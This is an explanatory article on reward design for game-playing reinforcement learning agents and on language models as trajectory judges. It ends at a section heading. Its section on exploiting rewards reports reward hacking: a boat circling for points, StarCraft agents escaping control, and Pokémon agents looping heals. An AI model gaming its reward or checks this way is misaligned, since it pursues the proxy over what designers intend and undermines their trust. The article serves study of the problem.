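# Reward design in complex games and the use of language models to judge trajectories

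## How a game-playing agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game. After each step it receives a number, called the reward, which is calculated by a rule. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go, Dota and Atari games, and to control robots.

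Reward design is the problem of choosing the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards. For a board game, the rule can be as simple as one point for a win. In a large game, with many ways to make progress and many ways to go wrong, it is hard to write a reward function that favours only good play. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to give part of that work to language models, which can read a description of a stretch of play and judge it.

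### States, actions and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first part of an online introduction to the field, defines the standard terms. A state is a complete description of the game at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives of that state, which may leave out things such as whatever lies behind a wall. An action is a move the game allows. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one stretch of play. If a game has a natural end, the stretch from start to finish is an episode.

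Training aims at the total reward over a trajectory, which is the return. Most methods count later rewards for less than early ones, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximize is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ a trajectory that the policy produces, r_t the reward at step t, and T the last step. E is the average over trajectories, which can vary because both the policy and the game may involve chance. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The discount makes the mathematics easier, since without it the sum over an endless game could be infinite. OpenAI notes that in practice people often try to maximize the undiscounted sum and use the discount only when they estimate how promising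 a position is.

A policy-gradient method uses these rewards to change the policy. A common choice in game research is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The current policy plays for a while, and the program records each observation, action and reward. For each recorded action, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the return was than the return expected from that position. A second network, the value function, learns alongside the policy to predict the expected return. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, and repeats the process with new play. It also limits how far each update can go. At the usual setting, once an action's probability has grown by a fifth, say from 10% to 12%, raising it further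 doesn't improve PPO's objective until the program has collected new play. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit. The algorithm uses only the numerical reward and has no information about what the designer intended.

### The key-and-door game

MiniGrid is a library of small grid-world games for testing learning algorithms. In one game, Unlock, the agent must fetch a key and open a locked door. The state is the full layout of walls, key and door, plus the agent's position. According to the Farama Foundation's *Unlock* page, the agent observes a patch of 7 by 7 squares, the direction it faces and the written mission "open the door". Three numbers describe each square, giving the kind of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The seven actions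 are turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done (which has no effect). An episode ends when the door opens or the agent runs out of steps.

Failure pays 0. Success pays

$$r = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}$$

and every step before the door opens pays nothing. Take a limit of 500 steps for illustration. An agent that opens the door at step 100 receives 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. At step 300 it receives 0.46, and at the very last step 0.1.

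Suppose PPO has recorded one episode of 100 steps and one of 300, and the value function predicted 0.64 for both, halfway between the two rewards. Without discounting, the actions in the quick episode get an advantage of about +0.18 and those in the slow one about −0.18. The update therefore makes the slow episode's actions less likely, even though the agent opened the door in that episode too. Discounting increases the ratio between the two episodes' returns from less than two to about thirteen. With γ = 0.99, the default in OpenAI's PPO code, the discounted return from the starting position is about 0.30 for the quick episode and 0.02 for the slow one.

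So even here the goal, the reward and the behaviour are separate things. The goal is what the designer wants, an open door. The reward function also favours speed, which the mission text does not mention, and leaves out anything else the designer might care about. If the agent drops the key once and picks it up again, it uses two extra steps and loses 0.0036 of reward, the same as if it had turned left and then right again. If the designer minds dropped keys but not idle turns, the formula does not reflect that preference.

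The behaviour is what the policy does after training, and it can fail to earn the reward as well as fail to achieve the goal. In Door Key, a related game with the same reward formula, the agent must fetch the key, unlock the door and then walk to a green square. The episode ends with a reward only if the agent reaches the square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the game is difficult to solve with classical algorithms because the reward is so rare. An agent that never reaches the square collects 0 in every episode, so no action appears better than any other and PPO has nothing to reinforce.

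Experiments on the 8-by-8 version give conflicting results on how serious this is. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plain PPO's mean success rate was at most 0.5% at all four sizes tested for the policy's internal representation. Adding an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that favours randomness in the policy, raised the mean to between 1.2% and 25.7%. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, report that PPO quickly learned the 8-by-8 game with one key. They had tuned PPO's settings on that version, and their training objective includes an entropy bonus, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Even with this tuning, PPO fell short of the best possible play on a 16-by-16 grid with four keys. The only method that came close also used logical rules from an easier version of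 the game to nudge the agent's choices.

The same reward function can therefore produce a competent policy or one that wanders until time runs out, depending on the size of the grid, the algorithm's settings and what the agent happens to find early on. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide to the algorithm, warns that the policy usually becomes less random during training, because it exploits the rewards it has already found, and that it can get stuck in mediocre behavior. One remedy is to reward intermediate steps, which is known as reward shaping. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), for instance, adds 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.4 for unlocking the door.

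### Where a language model can enter

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Such models usually have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and learn from several terabytes of text, according to *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They can take on a new task from written instructions, without further training. A vision-language model accepts images or video as well as text.

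Language models are appealing for reward design because they have background knowledge. An agent that starts from nothing has to discover by accident that keys open doors. A language model's training text contains that fact many times, and the model can apply it to a new description of play.

Cao and colleagues sort the uses of language models in reinforcement learning into four roles. A model can process information for the agent, design rewards, make decisions, or generate things such as simulated experience. Reward design itself covers several quite different arrangements, and a model can also influence training by selecting the experience from which the policy learns. The main points of entry are these:

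- Comparing episodes. The model reads short descriptions of two episodes and picks the better one, or declares a tie. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Preferences*, did this with the Unlock game. A small network learned to predict rewards from the model's answers, which are known as preference labels, and PPO trained the player on the predicted rewards.
- Labelling events. The model reads a caption, a short text about what has just happened in the game, and marks it as helpful or unhelpful, or chooses between two captions. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, applied this to NetHack, a dungeon game that reports events in text messages. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and queries a model at every step of Door Key.
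- Scoring video. A vision-language model receives frames from the screen and a description of the task, and returns a score for how well the frames match it. This needs no captions, but it depends on the model's eyesight. For robot tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) found that current vision-language models were much worse at giving rewards than models that judge text or still images.
- Writing reward code. The model receives a description of the game and writes a program that computes the reward. After that the program runs on its own, at no further cost in model calls. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses models in this way to set out a sequence of subgoals, with a reward for each, in games of the key-and-door type.
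- Grading or proposing trajectories. The model sorts through recorded attempts and picks those worth learning from, or writes better ones, and the policy then trains on the selection. Here the player is often a language model too.

When the model's output serves as a reward, it has to become a number before PPO can use it. Sometimes that number replaces the game's own reward, as in the experiments of Shen and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues instead add the two together:

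$$\bar r = r + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}$$

The first term, r, is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the game. The second, r^int, is the intrinsic reward, an added signal that encourages useful behaviour or exploration, and β sets its weight. If β is too small, the language model's judgments hardly affect training. If it is too large, the policy may learn to increase the intrinsic reward without learning to play the game well.

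When a model rates events as "low", "medium" or "high", the designer still has to choose a number for each rating. The ratings give an order but not the distances between them, and those distances matter because the return is a sum. If "high" is worth 0.75, two medium events add up to more than one high event when "medium" is worth 0.5, but not when it is worth 0.25.

### Judging play and playing

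A language model can also be the player, taking a description of the current situation as input and producing the next action as output. The model's role depends on how it is used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a single model with three different prompts to pick the actions, simulate the game's response and give the reward.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, make the same point with Jev, a model that reads a description of a situation and answers set questions about it without generating any text. Jev functions as a policy when asked which action to take and as a rater when asked how good an action is. They did not train Jev, but used it to help a separate learner by suggesting actions, judging when and what to explore, and rating which stored experience deserved more attention. Across nine MiniGrid tasks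 and three Atari games, the learner did better with this help than a standard learner did alone, including on tasks where the standard learner made no progress. Because the help included both suggesting actions and making judgments, the result does not show that judging is the better use of such a model.

One reason to use a language model as a judge rather than a player is that a judge doesn't have to process every step. The system that Zheng and colleagues built runs about 26,000 to 30,000 steps of NetHack per second on one machine, depending on how it turns the language model's labels into rewards. The language model, on a second machine, could label at most about 0.04% of the observations. That is far too slow for a player, which has to produce an action at every step. A judge can work at that rate because a smaller network, the reward model, can learn from the labelled sample and score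 the rest. Once training is over, the policy plays without the judge.

Errors also have different consequences in playing and judging. A player that mistakes a closed door for an open one wastes some steps. If a judge makes the same error, it rewards the policy for standing in front of closed doors, and PPO will make the policy do so more often.

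## Sparse rewards, shaping and the many terms a complex game needs

The simplest reward function for a game rewards only winning. It matches the goal accurately, because the policy with the highest expected return is the one that wins most often, and the designer doesn't need to know anything about strategy. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero at almost every step, but this also means that it gives the learner very little information.

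Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, shows how little information a reward for winning gives about individual actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions in April 2019. It chose an action about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. If the win is the only reward, all 20,000 actions share the credit or blame for the result, so even blunders get credit when the program wins. Good actions lead to more reward than bad ones only on average, over a great many games. A value function helps because it can register an improved position long before the game ends, but the program has to learn that function from the same rare signal.

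Discounting makes it even harder to learn from a distant reward. In their smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues normally used a discount horizon of 180 seconds of play, or about 1,350 steps. A win 20,000 steps away then counts for less than a millionth of its value, so the result provides almost no signal about the opening moves. For a run with rewards only for winning and losing, they raised the discount factor γ to 0.99996, a horizon of one hour, which makes the same win count for a little under half its value.

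A beginner may also never reach the reward, as in Door Key. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, each player spreads armies across a grid to find and capture the opponent's hidden base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy by having it play against itself. On normal maps, where the bases are at least 17 steps apart, an untrained policy rarely found the enemy base by chance. They kept the win-or-lose reward and changed the starting positions instead. Training began with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved through five stages to the full distance. The policy advanced a stage whenever it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent won 189 of 256 games against the player the game's community regards as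 the best of all time.

Most designers turn to reward shaping instead, which makes the reward dense, with a signal at many steps.

### Bonuses that change the task, and bonuses that don't

An added bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose the key-and-door game has a limit of 500 steps and the designer adds a reward of 0.2 each time the agent picks up the key. An agent that reaches the key at step 50 can spend the other 450 steps dropping it and picking it up again, which earns the bonus 225 times, for a total of 45. Opening the door gives a reward of less than 1 and ends the episode, so the best policy now leaves the door shut.

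Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that went towards the goal and lost none on the other half. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture on shaping.

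Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the game, higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the game's own reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Progress therefore earns a bonus, and undoing the progress costs the bonus again. To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode:

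$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds a term for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same term, so all the intermediate terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays best and nearly best policies stay nearly best. The same argument applies in the middle of a game, where shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by Φ(s) and so leaves their order unchanged.

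Suppose the potential Φ is 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.2, which is discounted to −0.198, so the two rewards cancel and the agent has wasted two steps. The shaping rewards also sum to zero if the agent picks up the key at step 50, carries it, and opens the door at step 100. Discounted to the start of the episode, the reward for picking up the key is 0.120. Carrying it gives −0.002 per step before discounting, or −0.047 in total after discounting, and opening the door gives a discounted reward of −0.073 because the potential returns to zero.

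A bonus that adds up to zero can still speed up learning because it arrives early. A learner that judges an action by the next few rewards and an estimate of what follows receives the 0.198 at once, long before it has learned that keys lead to open doors. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) analyzes this effect in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. It proves that, given the same experience, a learner with the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. The ideal guess would be the true value under the best policy, which is what the designer is trying to find, and a poor guess can slow learning.

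Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some game, unless the designer knows more about how the game works. Designers of large systems still seldom keep to the formula. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses without the guarantee.

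The formula is hard to apply because the designer must write a function that scores every possible state and falls again whenever progress is lost. Listing good events, such as killing an enemy, is easier. The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which training is unlikely to find in a complex game. A designer with a week of computing time may get a better policy from a bonus that has no guarantee.

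A shaped agent for Generals.io shows the gap between the best policy and the one that training finds. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, did keep to the formula, with this potential:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.3\,\phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\phi_{\text{castle}}, \qquad \phi_x = \frac{\log(x_{\text{agent}}/x_{\text{enemy}})}{\log(\text{max ratio})}$$

Castles are squares that produce armies, and the maximum ratio is a constant that keeps each part between −1 and 1. If that constant were 8, going from equal land to twice the opponent's land would raise the potential by 0.1, and losing that lead would lower it by the same amount. In theory, shaping does not change the best policy, but in practice the agent without it settled into gathering armies and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The shaped agent built up a material advantage and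 won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one.

More computing power has since weakened the case for shaping in this game. Straka and colleagues compared shaped and unshaped rewards in 2026, with four training runs for each. After 24 hours, the shaped runs led by an average of 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, or about 63%. They expect it to shrink further with longer training. Their final agent trained without shaping on roughly ten times as much play as these runs, but they did not train a shaped agent at that scale for comparison.

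### The Dota 2 reward

OpenAI Five is the best-documented case of a large reward built by hand. Its makers wanted a policy that wins, but they trained it on a list of 21 rewards and penalties, which they drew up once, at the start of the project, from team members' knowledge of the game. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
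| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its tier | every hero on the team |
| Death of the team's courier | −2 | every hero on the team |
| Death of a hero | −1 | that hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the killer |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | the hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | the hero who gains it |
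| Change in health | 2 × the change, on a curved scale | that hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | that hero |

Barracks and towers are buildings that protect the base, and the courier is a unit that carries items from the shop. Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which are already rewarded heavily, and the penalty reduces the total. A similar correction of −0.16 applies to the "last hit", the blow that kills a unit and collects its gold. With this many overlapping terms, a designer can't set the weight for one event without adding up the rewards for everything else it triggers.

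The health reward uses a curved scale, so each point of health is worth more when a hero has less of it left. Falling from full health to half lowers the reward by about 0.56, and falling from half to zero lowers it by about 1.44, not counting the penalty for dying.

Three further rules turn these entries into the rewards that the policy trains on. One subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, which makes the reward zero-sum. A win then gives each winner +5 and each loser −5.

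Another rule corrects for game time. Heroes become much stronger as the game goes on, so the late game produces far more kills and gold. Without a correction, training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that shrinks with the time T since the start:

$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i \times 0.6^{\,T / 10\ \text{min}}$$

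The nominal reward for a barracks is 6, compared with 5 for a win, but it shrinks as the game goes on. It falls to 6 × 0.216, or about 1.3, after 30 minutes and to about 0.6 after 45 minutes, while the reward for a win stays at 5.

The last rule is "team spirit", which sets how far the heroes share their rewards. If hero i has earned ρ_i, and the average over the team's five heroes is ρ̄, the hero receives

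$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0, that hero keeps the whole reward. With τ = 0.3, it gets 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. With τ = 1, all five get 0.2. The developers ultimately wanted τ = 1, because heroes can only win as a team. But a hero rewarded for a teammate's good move learns little about its own moves, so they started at 0.3, while the heroes were learning to fight, and raised τ during training.

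Berner and colleagues describe the reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, but say that the guarantees do not apply. The reward breaks the conditions in several ways. A hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing it, so a hero that gains 100 units, loses them and gains them again is rewarded twice. Under a true potential, the loss would cancel the first gain. Penalties such as the one for standing in the wrong lane build up over time, and no later state cancels them. The correction for game time stops even gains and losses of health from cancelling. A hero that regains a quarter of its health at minute 10 and loses it again at minute 20 gains more reward than it loses, because the factor has fallen from 0.6 to 0.36. With τ below 1, a hero can also earn reward for something that does nothing for the team, such as taking gold that a teammate would otherwise have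 collected.

OpenAI Five still won, and the team made only minor changes to the reward over ten months. This is probably in part because most of the listed events correlate with winning when both sides play seriously.

The hand-made terms may also have been less necessary than they seemed. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed them and rewarded only the result. To their surprise, the policy learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. It needed far more play than the shaped version to reach that rating. It remained weaker in the opening than in the fights near the end, which is consistent with the difficulty of crediting early actions for a distant result.

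### Design by trial and error

OpenAI wrote its reward once and left it almost unchanged, which is unusual. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, trains an agent, looks at what it does, changes the numbers and tries again. The reward can end up suiting one algorithm with one set of settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

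They tested for it in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

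The team trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the true score, then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. The rankings barely agreed, with a rank correlation between 0.04 and 0.12. For example, one function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent was well fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps over training, but with 0.99 it was well fed for only 5,000 to 20,000. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 functions, the highest correlation between two algorithms' rankings was 0.25, for PPO and a related method called A2C. Both performed best when the reward was the true score itself.

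Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, then had an hour each to build the best agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the makers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. They tried about four reward functions each, and 53% submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts, usually those with food and water in opposite corners.

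Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the study's definition, which is that one of their discarded rewards did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that gave about 138,000 well-fed steps with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, in favour of one that gave about 1,000. The measure is loose because it also includes people whose final choice was worse overall.

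The invalid rewards are more worrying, because no change of algorithm would fix them. Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was and assigned numbers in that order. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for both. The agent maximizes the sum of these rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step indefinitely. A trip to the food earns 0.3 on each of nine steps out, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of nine steps back, when the agent is hungry and thirsty again. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way out, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

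A toy game and a one-hour session may exaggerate the problem. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found that a fairly wide range of weights worked. When the reward had no term for effort, changing the weight on distance to the target by a factor of a thousand made hardly any difference. Once the reward included effort, weighting it too heavily made the agent fail at the task. The weights seem to matter most where two terms pull in opposite directions, as food and water do.

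Commercial games also keep changing, which complicates reward design. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), largely from the game company Electronic Arts, describes two obstacles to using reinforcement learning agents in production. Designing the reward usually takes an expert in reinforcement learning, and tuned weights may no longer suit the game after developers change its content or rules. In the paper's racing test, an expert's hand-tuned weights led to a success rate of 94%, compared with 80% for weights that a language model had adjusted.

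Better weights can't always fix a reward that has the wrong terms. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on the racing game, tuned the weights of two poorly performing reward functions to agree with a reward known to work. Retraining with the new weights improved the driving in one case but was not enough in the other.

### What a reward on single steps cannot express

The rewards described so far depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no reward of this kind can capture certain tasks, whatever terms and weights the designer chooses. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any direction but must keep to it.

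Two rooms are enough to see why. Each room has a left door and a right door, and both doors of the first room lead to the second. The designer accepts left-left and right-right equally and wants both to score higher than the mixed routes. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards in the two rooms, and V for the return of the two acceptable routes:

$$r_1(L) + \gamma\, r_2(L) = r_1(R) + \gamma\, r_2(R) = V$$

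The returns of the two mixed routes, left-right and right-left, contain the same four terms, so they also add up to 2V. The mixed routes therefore can't both score less than V, and at least one unacceptable route does at least as well as the acceptable ones. To prevent this, the reward in the second room would have to depend on which door the agent took in the first, which can't be determined from the agent's position.

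This can be fixed by adding the missing fact to the state. If the state includes the first door, a reward of 1 for choosing the same door again is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a follow-up by Abel's group resolves one of the original counterexamples by constructing new states in this way. Adding facts makes the state larger, and it grows quickly when the task depends on a long history.

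The limit is often harmless if the designer only wants a competent player. Rewarding the left door in both rooms produces an acceptable route, even though it wrongly ranks right-right last. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete list of the game's states, so it can't be used on a game like Dota 2.

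The limit matters more when the reward has to reproduce someone's ranking of whole trajectories. A person or language model that reads the full episode can easily tell whether the two doors matched, but a reward model that scores each step from the current observation alone cannot reflect that judgment in the policy's reward.

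## How agents exploit a written reward

Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The policy trains on the proxy reward and never receives the true reward, which is the designer's real standard.

### A boat race without a finish

In the computer game CoastRunners, motorboats race around a course. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe using this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

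The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why circling can be the best policy. Suppose a lap of the lagoon takes 10 steps and earns 3 points, while finishing the race at step 100 earns 50 points and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

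$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 3 \times 0.99^{10k} = \frac{3 \times 0.904}{1 - 0.904} \approx 28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 18$$

The circling boat pulls ahead in points on its eleventh lap, just after the other boat has crossed the line and stopped scoring. The designer could make finishing the better choice by raising the prize to about 78 points, or by changing the game. If the targets took 16 steps to reappear, circling would be worth only about 17 points, and the same reward function would favour racing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this case that a designer can't judge a reward function without considering the environment it will be used in.

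The learning algorithm worked as intended here. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame the reward, which acts like a shaping bonus that is not potential-based and so changes the best policy. They add that a weaker algorithm may never find such a loophole and may end up closer to what the designer wanted, so specifying the reward exactly can matter more as algorithms improve.

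Clark and Amodei suggested imitating human players, asking people to evaluate episodes, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

Similar loops have occurred in other games. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them reported by the researchers involved. One comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Some of those units can regrow their shields, and the trained policies let the shields regrow and then shot them down again instead of destroying the units.

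In early StarCraft experiments without reward shaping, the agents still exploited the reward. They learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. The reward went up, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the games.

### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, has many more places where a reward can go wrong. The player explores a large world, catches creatures called Pokémon, trains them in battles and defeats a series of "gym leaders". A player may need tens of thousands of button presses to reach an important goal.

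Peter Whidden, whose 2023 video about training an agent on the game drew millions of views, first rewarded the agent for novelty, meaning any screen that differed enough from every screen it had seen before. Dharna and colleagues quote his account, in which the reward got the agent out of the starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

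Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, a team that included Whidden, used a reward with four terms:

- Events: 2 for each completed event, such as beating a trainer or advancing a quest.
- Navigation: 0.005 for each map square the agent has not yet visited in the episode.
- Healing: 2.5 times the fraction of its health that a Pokémon regains, added up over the party of up to six.
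- Levels: 0.5 for each level the party's Pokémon have between them, up to a total of 22, and 0.125 for each level above that.

At these rates, 400 new squares earn as much as one event, and so does restoring 80% of one Pokémon's health.

The team trained policies with PPO on roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent started after an opening errand and had Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage over Brock, the first gym leader. The team then removed or changed individual reward terms and tried other starting Pokémon. The table gives averages over five training runs, each measured at its best point.

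| Version | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty, the second leader | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 |
| No navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 |
| Full reward, starting with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 |
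| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 9 |

With the full reward, the agent usually reached Cerulean City, but it took about 25,000 steps, compared with about 11,000 for skilled human players. It never completed the last objective there, which the human players completed in all 30 of their playthroughs.

The navigation reward was necessary but easy to set too high. Without it, the agent visited about 35 squares and made no progress. When the reward was multiplied by ten, 40 new squares earned as much as an event, so the agent did almost nothing but explore. It avoided even battles and menus because they use up steps.

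The healing reward produced a loop like the one in the lagoon. Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed drains an opponent's health and restores Bulbasaur's. The agent used it against wild Zubats, which also have a draining move, so the two could pass health back and forth almost endlessly. The agent received a reward for each gain in health and no penalty for each loss, whereas the Dota 2 reward counted both gains and losses. An exchange that restored 10% of Bulbasaur's health would add 0.25, so eight exchanges would equal the reward for one event. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center for one more healing reward. Several other versions each had at least one run in which the agent fought wild Pokémon near the player's home and returned to the player's mother for healing.

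Removing the term let runs with Bulbasaur reach Cerulean City, but runs with Squirtle beat Misty much less often. The agent also stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, which serve as restart points, so it had to walk back from the first town whenever its whole party fainted.

The level reward, in contrast, may have been unnecessary. Without it, the agent completed slightly more objectives on average, and its strongest Pokémon reached the same level as with it. Results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

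The discount factor also had an unintended effect. When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle, and choosing a Pokémon earns an immediate reward. With the team's discount factor of 0.997, delaying an event reward of 2 by one step reduces its value by 0.006. A reward of 2 for beating Brock, more than 3,000 steps away, adds at most 0.00024 to the value of the choice, or about 1/25 as much.

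No version got past a tree that blocks the way to the third gym. The player has to find an item, use it to teach a Pokémon the move Cut, and use that move in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires these actions. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need another reward term for this, which could open new loopholes. A later project's agent beats the whole game with some caveats, according to *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, the final page of the project's write-up. That agent relied on many rewards built from knowledge of the game and on scripts for some tasks, although for each script there is a winning run without it. The developers liked the rewards tied to particular maps least, but did not know how to do without them while the agent couldn't understand the game's text.

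### Penalties for loops and button-mashing

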